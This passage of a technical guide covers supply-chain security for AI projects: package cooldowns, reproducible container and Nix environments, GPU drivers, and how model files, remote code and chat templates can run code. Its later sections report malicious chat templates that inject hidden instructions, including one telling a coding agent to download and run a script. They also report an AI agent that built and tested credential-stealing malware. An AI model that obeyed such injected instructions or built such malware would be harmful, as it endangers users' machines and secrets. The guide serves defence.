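Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the cooldown for security updates. insanitybit describes how an attacker could exploit this by publishing a malicious version and then registering a CVE against an older one, so that bots rush out the malware as an urgent fix. Woodruff replies that a maintainer has to approve a security advisory on GitHub. This would stop a thief who has only a PyPI token, but not one who has taken over the maintainer's account. The attacker in LiteLLM's October compromise had owner-level access to every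 repository, so the approval requirement might not have been much of an obstacle.

A person should therefore check the fix before the project skips the cooldown. The advisory should describe a flaw that exists in the old code, and the change should be limited to what the fix requires. A supposed security release that adds a `.pth` file or a new dependency needs an explanation.

The exception should also be as narrow as possible. Setting pip's cooldown to `P0D` removes it for everything that the command installs, including transitive dependencies. uv can make an exception for one package and limit it to a date, so that the fix is allowed but later releases are not:

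`exclude-newer-package = { vllm = "2026-02-03T00:00:00Z" }`

The team should remove this line once the fixed version is older than the normal cooldown, because otherwise uv will keep ignoring later vLLM releases. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has an experimental cooldown that needs no such clean-up. The developer requests one exact version, and Cargo records it in the lock file without creating an exemption.

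### A policy for three kinds of update

A fix is urgent when an attacker can reach the flaw in the project as it runs. A vLLM server that accepts videos from strangers needed the February 2026 fix as soon as possible, while a text-only server could wait. If the fix is urgent, the team should skip the cooldown for that package alone, test the new version in a job without credentials, and deploy it the same day. Skipping the cooldown is reasonable because the flaw is confirmed and public, while the new release is unlikely to be malicious and a quick review reduces that risk further. Advisory databases can lag, as they did for the vLLM flaw, so someone should also follow the announcements of any package that handles outside input.

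For routine updates, a weekly lock refresh with a seven-day cooldown is a reasonable default. New releases then reach the project 7 to 14 days after publication, close to the median delay Liu and colleagues found for security updates. A three-day cooldown would bring in bug fixes sooner and would have stopped nearly all the short attacks of 2026, but it leaves less time to detect attacks like `torchtriton`. Extending the cooldown from seven days to 14 would have stopped only one more of the ten attacks Woodruff examined. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that a one-week cooldown causes developers very little friction, though Semgrep sells security tools.

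Research code that exists to reproduce a published result should keep its lock file unchanged, because a new version of a numerical library can alter the result. If the original project had no lock file, setting `exclude-newer` to the paper's date limits uv to packages available at the time. Old versions keep their security flaws, and more of these become known as the code ages. The code should therefore run on an isolated machine without credentials and process only files from sources the team trusts. Before offering the code as a service to other people, the team needs to scan the locked versions and update them.

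## Rebuilding the same environment

A lock file pins the versions of a project's Python packages, but those packages depend on system libraries and a GPU driver that the lock file does not cover. Someone who installs from the same lock file on another machine, or two years later, can therefore get an environment that behaves differently. A team can deal with this by storing the finished environment or by keeping a recipe precise enough to rebuild it.

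### Three levels of sameness

People mean different things when they call two environments the same. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, separate three levels:

- Rebuildable: the build still finishes without an error, whatever versions it installs.
- Functionally reproducible: the new environment contains the same packages at the same versions. A looser form accepts versions that share the same major or minor number.
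- Bitwise reproducible: the build yields exactly the same bytes.

A build that finishes may be enough for someone who only wants to continue an old project. Debugging usually needs identical versions, because a bug may exist in only one release. Scientific replication needs them too. A bitwise match further supports a replication by showing that the published source code produces the program the researchers ran.

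Bitwise reproducibility lets outsiders check a published program for tampering by rebuilding it from source and comparing the hashes. The comparison works only if every byte matches, because a harmless difference, such as a timestamp, changes the hash just as malware would.

Identical versions also matter for security, because a rebuild that installs newer packages is in effect an update that nobody reviewed.

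A recipe can work on every machine today and still fail next year. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility in space (on another machine) from reproducibility in time (at a later date). Container recipes are much more reproducible in space than in time.

### Why a Dockerfile is not an environment

This Dockerfile starts from an image with Python 3.11, adds the video library FFmpeg and installs a project's Python packages:

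```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y ffmpeg
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
```

The first line refers to the base image by a tag, which the publisher can move to a newer image. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of `alpine:3.21`, a small Linux image. The tag might point to version 3.21.1 today and 3.21.4 in three months. Publishers move tags so that rebuilt images receive security patches.

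The second line uses apt-get, Debian Linux's package installer, which installs whatever version of FFmpeg Debian offers on the day it runs. Debian archives its past package collections, but apt-get uses the archive only if the developer changes its settings, as Reproducible Builds' *source date epoch* explains.

Docker's cache can cause further differences. Docker saves the result of each instruction and reuses it while the instruction stays the same. If a developer puts `apt-get update` on its own line and later adds a package to the line below, Docker reuses the old package list. The developer may then get an outdated version of the package, while a colleague with an empty cache gets the current one.

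The last line is reproducible only if `requirements.txt` is a full lock with hashes.

Two builds with the same package versions usually still differ byte for byte, partly because each build writes the current time into files and the image's metadata. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, lists other causes, such as the path of the build directory, the order in which the file system lists files, and the order in which parallel tasks finish. Developers can set a fixed time with the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) adds that Docker and Podman also need an option that rewrites the timestamps inside the image. Docker leaves this option off by default because rewriting them takes extra work.

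Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested how often building a Dockerfile twice produces bit-for-bit identical images. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories with at least five stars that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, 1,123 had a Dockerfile that built. When Solarin built each of these twice on the same system, 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical, which raised the total to 21.3%. The remaining 884 still differed, often because the images contained installation logs, package caches or compiled files.

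One of the Dockerfiles belongs to llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models. Solarin points out that the Dockerfile leaves package caches in the image. The larger problem for supply-chain security is that it upgrades every system package and installs pip, pytest and CMake without specifying versions, so each build takes the newest releases.

Even if two builds on the same day match, a build next year may differ. Solarin's example of a reproducible Dockerfile pins the base image by its hash and Flask to version 3.0.0, but it does not pin Flask's own dependencies. A new release of any of them could change the result.

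### Storing an image or rebuilding it

A finished image does not change. The server that stores it, called a registry, identifies it by a digest, which is a SHA-256 hash of its contents. A Dockerfile can request a base image by digest instead of relying on the tag alone:

`FROM python:3.11-slim@sha256:<digest>`

If a team records an image's digest and uses it to pull the image, Docker uses that exact image even if the publisher moves the tag. In LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, on 21 October, a team that had recorded the digest of an earlier image would have kept getting that image while the tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to a malicious one.

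The disadvantage is that the team no longer receives security patches automatically. Docker's scanning service can open a pull request when a newer base image appears, so the team can review the change before accepting it. The cooldowns in uv and pip do not cover base images, so the team has to apply its own waiting period to these pull requests.

Stored images can also become unavailable. Malka and colleagues found the original registry address of 3,620 images from 2023, but less than two years later only 1,541 were still available. A team that may need an old image should keep its own copy, which can take up several gigabytes. The team also needs a working recipe, because an image usually runs on only one type of processor and is hard to inspect or modify.

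### Rebuilding 5,298 Docker images

The Docker study measured how often such recipes still work later. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann started with an October 2023 collection of logs from over 500,000 GitHub Actions runs. They selected runs that built an image with Docker's own build action, because the logs showed the exact commit and settings. They excluded runs they could not repeat faithfully, such as those that used secrets or prepared files outside Docker. This left 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023, and they repeated each one in a fresh virtual machine.

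Of these, 3,836 (72%) still built. A missing base image explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures.

A comparison with the originals was possible for 1,116 rebuilt images. Trivy, a scanner that attackers later compromised, listed the packages in both images for 1,096 of these pairs.

| What matched between the original and the rebuilt image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
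| The same packages and major versions | 406 | 37% |
| The same packages, major and minor versions | 271 | 25% |
| The same packages in identical versions | 70 | 6% |
| Identical contents in every file | 4 | 0.4% |

In the table, an image counts as a match only if every package matches. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of packages had changed version, but fewer than 3% differed in major or minor version. Most changes were therefore small updates, which might not matter to someone who wants working software but do matter to someone tracing a bug or trying to keep out unreviewed releases.

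Not one rebuilt image had the same digest as its original, since none of the projects had set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`.

Malka and colleagues also checked whether common advice for writing Dockerfiles helps. They collected recommendations from 60 publications and tested each Dockerfile against the relevant rules, mostly with the checking program hadolint. The rules included specifying package versions, deleting temporary files and using official base images. Together, they explained 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact versions. They explained the most variation, 27%, in the share of files that were identical.

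Pinning can still help, but advice that covers only what a Dockerfile lists leaves much of the environment free to change. One rule requires only that the base image have an explicit tag, so `python:3.11-slim` passes even though the publisher can move that tag. A Dockerfile can also give exact versions for the packages it names while their dependencies change.

Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did better. Of 121 official Dockerfiles from October 2023, 106 (88%) still built. Their quality may be the reason, but official images also tend to contain less software than ordinary applications.

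The sample covers general software projects, not AI projects in particular. AI images have the same movable tags and system packages, and many add GPU libraries and fast-changing Python packages, so they probably don't last any better. The comparison also covers only images that somebody had kept, which may come from better-maintained projects. The 72% is still more informative than Solarin's 56%, because it applies to Dockerfiles known to have worked once, while some of Solarin's may never have built.

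### How Nix and Guix work

Nix and Guix are package managers that record everything that goes into a build. They treat a package as the result of a function whose inputs are the source code, dependencies, compiler and build settings. For example, Nix builds version 7.2 of the text editor nano in these steps:

1. A recipe gives the address and hash of nano's source code, the library `ncurses` that nano needs, and the build settings.
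2. Nix turns the recipe into a complete build plan called a derivation, which refers to one exact build of `ncurses` and of every other tool.
3. Nix computes a hash from these inputs and puts it in the name of nano's output directory.
4. If a server of prebuilt packages, called a binary cache, has a directory with that name, Nix downloads it. Otherwise, Nix builds nano in a sandbox that contains only the listed inputs.

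Nix includes a hash of a package's build inputs in the name of its directory, so if the compiler or a library such as `ncurses` changes, Nix creates a new directory beside the old one. Several versions of a package can therefore exist on one machine. A single Git repository, Nixpkgs, contains the recipes for about 100,000 packages. A project that records one commit of Nixpkgs fixes the versions of its compilers, system libraries and Python packages together, much as a lock file does for Python packages alone.

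The Nix hash identifies the inputs that should produce a package, while a hash in a Python lock file identifies a file's contents. Two machines can use the same inputs and still get different bytes. A user who downloads a prebuilt package also has to trust the cache, which Zwinger lists among the problems that Nix has not solved.

Malka and colleagues first tested whether Nix could recreate old build environments. They worked out the build plans for about 7 million packages from 200 past versions of Nixpkgs, and 99.99% of the output paths matched the historical ones. They then tried to rebuild the packages of a six-year-old version, and 14,452 (99.94%) of the 14,461 that had built in 2017 built again. Three of the nine failures happened because a build script rejected the machine's operating system or kernel, which shows that the sandbox does not hide the machine completely.

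*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 709,816 builds from 17 versions of Nixpkgs dated between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% of builds succeeded in every version. The share that matched the original byte for byte rose over time and was between 69% and 91%, apart from a drop in 2020. Among Python packages, it rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023, but fell to 6.01% in June 2020 because an update to pip changed how it compiled Python files. A change to one tool used by thousands of packages can therefore make nearly all of them unreproducible. Dates written into the output accounted for about 15% of the mismatches.

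The Nix experiments had an advantage over the Docker study because they took source code and dependencies from the Nix cache, so builds still worked when an original download site had disappeared. The Docker rebuilds relied on what public servers still offered. The comparison is fair for everyday use because people normally use Nix with the cache, but the results do not show what would happen without it.

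Guix follows the same principles and writes its recipes in the programming language Scheme. Its `time-machine` command recreates the package collection as it was at a chosen Git commit. In *Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science*, Bissuel, Orveillon and colleagues (2025) use it to make images for Apptainer, a container program for shared clusters. They list the packages in one file and the Guix commits in another, and Guix packs the environment into an archive that Apptainer can run.

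In tests by Bissuel and colleagues, a molecular simulation ran equally fast in the container and directly on the machine, but training a small neural network was slower in the container. They attribute the slowdown to the large number of files the program writes in each training round. Some of their software could not be packaged with Guix, and the images for that software are larger and less reproducible.

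### A combined numerical and AI project

AI projects are harder for these tools to handle because vendors release much of the GPU software only as compiled files. *Nix to the Rescue for a Reproducible HPC-AI Software Stack* (Du, Gratien and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that connects C++ numerical solvers with Python neural networks. The team first loaded the cluster's own versions of CUDA and of MPI, a system for communication between processes, and installed the rest with Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing. For remote machines, they put the Conda environment inside an Apptainer image.

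This arrangement had three problems. The C++ build tool, CMake, could not find Conda's libraries until developers set several paths by hand. CMake also used libraries installed on the developer's machine without warning, so a project could work there and fail on the cluster. If one project depended on another, somebody had to combine the two environments manually. To avoid this, developers sometimes copied the source code of a small project into a larger one, which hides the copied code from vulnerability scanners.

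One team used Nix to declare its Python and C++ packages together in one file. That file produces both the developer's working environment and an Apptainer image, so nobody has to maintain a separate container recipe. CMake finds the declared libraries without extra settings and can't pick up undeclared ones from the machine. Projects can refer to each other by Git address.

Du and colleagues packaged NVIDIA's version of PyTorch for Nix by extracting the compiled files from NVIDIA's Docker image and changing them to load their libraries from Nix's directories. Nix can deliver the same files every time, but it cannot rebuild them from source, so anyone who uses them still has to trust NVIDIA's binaries and the people who repackaged them.

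Nixpkgs can also lack newer machine-learning packages. When the team wrote its paper, Nixpkgs did not include DeepXDE, a library for solving equations with neural networks, and `onnxscript` was available only in its unstable collection. The team had to package such software itself or combine several versions of Nixpkgs. The development environment and the production build also needed separate build settings, which the team combined in a single CMake file.

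Learning Nix takes time because its language is unfamiliar to most scientists. Du and colleagues argue that this effort is needed only once, whereas environment errors keep coming back, and that language models now help by writing Nix files and explaining errors. That may be right for a team that maintains a mixed C++ and Python project for years. However, Du and colleagues did not measure the time either approach took, and a short project with only Python packages may never save enough time to make up for learning Nix.

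### Conda and Spack

Conda covers more of an environment than pip and less than Nix. It installs Python itself, Python packages, and compiled libraries such as CUDA in one directory per environment. An ordinary Conda environment file often contains version ranges, so two people who use it at different times can get different software.

Lock files solve this part of the problem. Tools such as conda-lock and Pixi choose the versions once and record the address and hash of every package file for each platform. This covers libraries that a Python lock file can't list. The lock file works only while the package server keeps those files, and it doesn't describe how to rebuild them. It also doesn't stop a C++ build from finding libraries elsewhere on the machine, which was the problem Du and colleagues had. Using Conda with a lock file inside a container removes most of that risk, and it is much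 easier to learn than Nix.

Spack is a package manager for supercomputers that builds software with the compiler and for the processor type that the user chooses. By default it uses the host machine's compilers and basic system libraries, which suits clusters with specialised hardware but makes the builds less portable. Du and colleagues chose Nix over Spack because of this reduced portability. They ruled out Guix because they lacked the administrator rights needed to install it on their workstation.

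Spack can still produce portable images. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *HPC Containers for EBRAINS*, used it to build images of brain-simulation software and ran the same image files on one cluster in Czechia and one in Germany. The images worked on both, even though their versions of the compiler and communication software differed from those on the clusters.

### What no image contains

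A container uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an image can't include it. The GPU driver also stays outside the image because part of it runs in the kernel. The other part, a library called `libcuda.so`, has to match the kernel part, so the container runtime mounts the host's copy when the container starts. Two servers can therefore run an image with the same digest but use different GPU drivers.

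The CUDA libraries inside the image need a driver that is new enough. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* gives the oldest driver for each major version:

| CUDA version in the image | Oldest driver that can run it |
|---|---|
| 11.x | 450 |
| 12.x | 525 |
| 13.x | 580 |

Newer drivers can run older CUDA versions, but older drivers normally can't run a newer major version. For example, PyTorch 2.11.0 from PyPI uses CUDA 13.0 on Linux. On a server with driver 570, it would normally fail with an initialisation error, while a PyTorch build for CUDA 12 would work. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* describes an extra package that lets some programs use a newer major version than the driver supports.

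A driver that meets the minimum version for a CUDA release may still be too old for some programs. Each CUDA release has a corresponding driver series, which is 615 for CUDA 13.4 according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*. A CUDA 13.4 program can start on driver 580, but a feature that needs the newer driver will return an error. Programs that deliver their GPU code in PTX, an intermediate format that the driver compiles, also fail on a driver older than the series for their CUDA version.

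Singh and colleagues built their GPU image with CUDA 12.2, although the two clusters had 12.4 and 13.0, because the older version runs on more machines. This choice may have slowed one GPU simulation, which ran slower in the container by a constant proportion, but they have not yet investigated whether the CUDA version was the cause. They also warn that a container can silently switch to a slower network connection, which an expert has to spot in the logs.

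The processor and GPU can also change numerical results. *mlr3torch* (2026), a paper on an R package for deep learning, notes that PyTorch's core library chooses different calculation routines depending on the hardware, and that these do not give exactly the same numbers. Retraining a model in an identical image can therefore produce different weights. The package's developers published separate GPU and CPU Docker images on the research archive Zenodo. Anyone who publishes an image should also list the GPU model, processor type and driver version.

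Models and datasets may also be missing from an image. If a program downloads a model by name when it starts, the image's digest doesn't determine which version the program will get. The project has to record the model's exact commit on the hub, or copy the files into the image.

### Choosing for three kinds of project

For a project on a laptop, a Python lock file with hashes is usually enough. The team should also record the exact Python version and, if the project uses a GPU, the driver version. If the project needs compiled libraries that PyPI does not supply, a Conda lock file is a reasonable next step. A Docker image adds little during everyday work, but when the team publishes a result, it is worth making one and archiving it with the source code and lock file.

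On a shared cluster, users rarely have administrator rights, so Apptainer is the usual choice. The team should first ask for the cluster's driver version and choose a CUDA version that the driver supports. It can then build an image elsewhere from a base image with a fixed digest and a hashed lock file, copy the image file to the cluster and record its hash. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) suggests checking whether the computing centre offers base images that suit its drivers and network. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a cluster with driver 580 whose staff maintain PyTorch images for CUDA 12.1, 12.4 and 13.0. When they install a new driver, they publish new images and keep the old ones so that students can finish their work in the same environment. Nix or Guix is worth learning if a project combines Python with its own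 compiled code and has to last for many years.

A production service should never install packages when it starts. The team should build the image once in its pipeline, from a fixed base digest and hashed Python packages, then test that image and deploy it by digest. Every server will then run the files that passed the tests, and the team can return to the previous image if something goes wrong. A weekly rebuild can include base-image and system-package updates along with the refreshed lock file, but urgent security fixes need a rebuild the same day. Before either kind of release, the team should test the image on a server with the production driver. Rebuilding the image does not patch the driver, so the team should schedule driver updates separately.

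## How loading a model can run code

A project that locks its packages and fixes its image by digest still has to load a model that somebody else published. The weights may be in a pickle file, which can call functions during loading. The model's repository usually also contains configuration files and a chat template, and sometimes Python code. Any of these can affect the machine that loads the model.

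### Pickle as a small program

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Python's pickle loader as a virtual machine. A pickle file is a list of instructions, which the loader carries out one at a time. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers and text, some import a Python function or class by name, and some call what was imported. When the instructions end, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

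Pickle uses function calls because it cannot rebuild some objects from simple values alone. A class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and the loader calls the function to recreate the object.

Kellas and colleagues give a harmless example, a small library in which a `Model` object contains a `Tensor` (an array of weights). The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function called `read_weights_to_tensor` and the name of a file, say `weights.bin`. Leaving out some bookkeeping, loading the model goes like this:

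| Step | What the loader does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports the class `Model` and creates an empty instance | empty model |
| 2 | Adds an empty dictionary and the text "weights" | empty model, dictionary, "weights" |
| 3 | Imports `read_weights_to_tensor` | empty model, dictionary, "weights", function |
| 4 | Adds the function's argument | empty model, dictionary, "weights", function, "weights.bin" |
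| 5 | Calls the function with the argument | empty model, dictionary, "weights", tensor |
| 6 | Stores the tensor in the dictionary under "weights" | empty model, filled dictionary |
| 7 | Copies the dictionary's contents into the model | finished model |

Step 5 runs ordinary Python code. In this example the code only reads a file, but the standard pickle loader does not check which function the pickle specifies, so an attacker can choose one that runs a shell command. Inspecting the loaded object is too late, because the command has already run. The loader also follows the instructions in order, so a harmful call near the beginning takes effect even if the rest of the pickle is damaged and loading fails.

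PyTorch's traditional weights files work the same way. Each is an archive containing a pickle and, separately, the raw numbers. The pickle calls a PyTorch function to rebuild each tensor, so a loader that refused every function call could not open an ordinary file. PyTorch instead offers a restricted loader that permits only listed operations. The option `weights_only=True` turns it on, and `torch.load` has used it by default since PyTorch 2.6.

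PyTorch's default restriction protects only programs that don't turn it off. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, turns it off because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. Flair users therefore get the unrestricted loader without asking for it. PyTorch also doesn't protect programs that call Python's own `pickle.load`.

Pickle files are still common. In March 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues, about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained one, and 21% offered the model in no other format. Many repositories keep a pickle for older programs alongside a safer copy. The safer copy helps only if the program opens it. In Transformers, setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents the library from falling back to the pickle.

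Attackers have used pickle on the hub repeatedly. A year after the February 2024 disclosure, the security company ReversingLabs reported another case. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the hub's security checks had not flagged either of the two models involved. The model the researchers examined looked like a test of the technique, so it is weak evidence that anyone was harmed.

### Formats that hold weights and metadata

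Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A Safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers come after the header. For example, a tensor of two rows and three columns, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, and the header gives its position as bytes 0 to 24 of the data. The loader copies those bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything.

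GGUF, released in 2023, is the usual format for running language models on personal computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. It also stores tensors as plain numbers, but it holds more metadata. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a typical Safetensors repository needs several JSON files beside the weights, while GGUF puts roughly the same contents, including the chat template, into one file.

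The formats also differ in how they treat data that the header doesn't list. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that GGUF programs read only the parts of the file listed in the header and ignore the rest. Someone could append a whole program after the last tensor, and the model would load normally without a warning. The Safetensors loader refuses a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly. Appended data cannot run by itself, but an attacker can store malware there until something else extracts it.

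Several other formats fall between pickle and Safetensors in risk. Kellas and colleagues report that TorchScript (PyTorch's format for saving a model together with its program) and HDF5 (which the Keras library used for years) allow executable content. They also report that TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, though they know of no real attack through either format.

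### Python code in the repository

A model repository can contain harmful code even if its weights file is safe. Some models use an architecture that the Transformers library does not include, so their publishers supply the Python code for it. The `auto_map` entry in the repository's `config.json` names the files to use. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers runs those files with the user's own permissions before it reads any weights.

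A campaign on 24 November 2026 relied on this option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. A new Hugging Face account published a model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, that contained a credential stealer instead of real weights. The `auto_map` entry pointed to the malicious Python code. Two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the program that processes it.

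The malware read environment variables and any Kubernetes service account token it found. Such a token lets a program act within a company's server cluster. The malware then saved the results to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets, including an API key and a database password.

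JFrog concluded from those secrets, with high confidence, that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was running GPT-5.4 inside ARTEX. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes ARTEX as a tool for authorised security testing, released in July 2026, that criminals soon adopted. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

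Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its code looked for settings that resemble those of one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The campaign failed, but an agent that can produce a new variant in a few hours makes repeated attempts easy.

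Leaving `trust_remote_code` off blocks this route, but some models cannot load without their own code. A team that needs one of those models should read its Python files and then pin the commit with the `revision` option, since the publisher can change the code at any time. If `auto_map` points to code in a different repository, `revision` does not apply to it, and the team has to pin that code's commit separately with `code_revision`.

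### Start scripts and wrappers

Attackers can also skip the loading library and ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that detects personal information in text. The attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word and told users to download the repository and run a start script, which fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

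The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators suspect that the attackers inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the download count is not a reliable measure of how many people were affected. They found six more repositories with a similar script. Five had "GGUF" in their names, so someone who chose one because GGUF is a safe format could still have run the malware.

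Wrapper scripts are less conspicuous because they have a legitimate use. A wrapper assembles the model's prompt and may edit the answer before the user sees it, often with settings from a JSON or YAML file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a malicious change between the wrapper, which contained a hidden marker, and the settings file, which contained hashes. The altered behaviour appeared only when the two matched, so someone who inspected either file alone would have had little to notice. The researchers ran this attack on fifteen models without changing any weights.

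The attack alters only the text that users see, for instance by adding a banner to the answer. It also needs a secret key when the program runs, which neither file contains. An attacker would have to get that key into the victim's settings, and someone with that much access often has simpler options. The more practical concern is that teams often check a model's weights but not the scripts around them. A Python wrapper is ordinary code, so an attacker who can change it could do much more than add a banner.

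### Chat templates

A program uses a chat template to turn a conversation into the single continuous text that a language model receives. The template is a small script in the Jinja2 template language that typically goes through the messages in order and puts a marker before and after each one to separate the user's words from the model's. GGUF files contain the template, while Safetensors repositories keep it in a separate file such as `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

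The template runs for every prompt and can contain conditions. A normal template only adds the markers, but a malicious one could also check whether the user's question contains the word "recipe" and, if so, insert an instruction to recommend a certain website. The chat window would still show only the user's question, and the model would treat the inserted text as part of the conversation.

Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this with GGUF files in July. It also found that attackers could make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so a review has to examine the file itself. Pillar Security had informed Hugging Face and LM Studio in June, but neither classed the problem as a vulnerability in its platform, and both left users to vet models. Düzgün notes that Fogel and colleagues later tested such templates on 18 models and four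 programs for running them. Some of the templates took over an agent's use of its tools.

Many people are exposed because they download models that a third party has repackaged. According to Pillar Security, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models as of January 2026, which use less precise numbers to save memory, and about 88% of those distributions were in GGUF format. Templates are short and readable, though, so anyone who opens one can spot an inserted condition.

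Template code can also threaten the machine directly. Jinja2 templates can reach Python functions unless the program running them restricts what they may do. Transformers uses a restricted version of Jinja2, called a sandbox, which blocked the template in the November campaign. ThreatRoundup warns that some inference servers run Jinja2 without a sandbox.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

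In November 2026, Düzgün found altered chat templates in public models. On 26 November, he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. Five of those, about one in 45,000, were malicious, and they had 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which offered "uncensored" models, versions modified to refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows program hidden after its last tensor. The program could give the attacker remote control of the computer, steal browser passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The templates were clean until 26 November, days after the upload, when the attacker rewrote them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the program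 and start it.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who run coding agents on local models. When a message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is", so an ordinary question could have triggered the instruction. Investigators did not recover everything the script would have installed.

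Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. A Mir2k victim had to copy the command from the model's answer and run it. The timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run commands. If the agent asked for approval each time, the user could have refused, but otherwise it could have completed the attack alone.

As in the LiteLLM case, downloads are a weak measure of victims, and the number of victims here is probably much lower than 2,428. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of those downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program with a clean template that would not have prompted them to start it. No figure exists for how many people ran the command.

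Düzgün's result may understate the number of malicious models. He looked for altered templates and hidden data, so his result does not rule out malicious pickles or Python files elsewhere on the hub. It also covers only one day, so it would not include, for example, the 13 repositories from the JFrog case, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

Because the Mir2k templates were changed late, a team that had inspected the first version and kept downloading the latest one would have received the altered template with the same weights. Recording the commit of the reviewed version prevents this, but it would not have removed the hidden program. Checking for data after the last tensor can find that program.

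Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the timdedid models was still available that day from Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by matching the hash Ollama listed for the file to the one in Düzgün's report. Copies on users' computers also remain until somebody deletes them.

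### Flaws in the loading libraries

The settings described so far work only if the loading library applies them correctly. The best-known failure is CVE-2025-32434, disclosed in April 2025. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run code even if the user followed the standard advice and loaded it with `weights_only=True`. The restriction covered pickles, but `torch.load` passed TorchScript files to a different loader. Version 2.6.0 fixed this.

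PyTorch had to repair the restricted loader again in 2026. CVE-2026-24747 allowed a malicious file to corrupt the program's memory even with `weights_only=True`, which could lead to code execution. Version 2.10.0 contains the fix, so it is a sensible minimum for loading pickles from untrusted sources.

vLLM had a similar problem with remote code. From version 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0, it could run the Python files named in `auto_map` when the server started, even if the operator had not allowed remote code (CVE-2026-22807). The 0.14.1 release that fixed the video flaw described earlier also contains this repair.

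Before version 0.2.72, the Python package llama-cpp-python processed chat templates from GGUF models without a sandbox, so a template could run Python code as the model loaded (CVE-2024-34359). JFrog describes this as the only publicly known case in which loading a GGUF model could run code, and says that Ollama and other GGUF programs were not vulnerable to it.

Even a file with no template can exploit bugs in the code that reads it. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) analyses CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in how Ollama processed GGUF files. An attacker who could reach an Ollama server over the network could send it a crafted file, without a password, and obtain part of the program's memory. The flaw leaks data and does not run code, but a model server's memory may hold other users' prompts or keys. An Ollama server last updated before May 2026 should be upgraded before it accepts any more files.

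### What can run, and when

| Format or file | What can execute | When | Setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights (often `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`) | Any Python function that the file names | While the file loads | `weights_only=True` in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later; no effect on `pickle.load` |
| Safetensors weights | Nothing by design | – | `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers, to avoid opening a pickle instead |
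| GGUF weights | Nothing by design, but the reading program may have a flaw | While the file loads | None; keep the program up to date |
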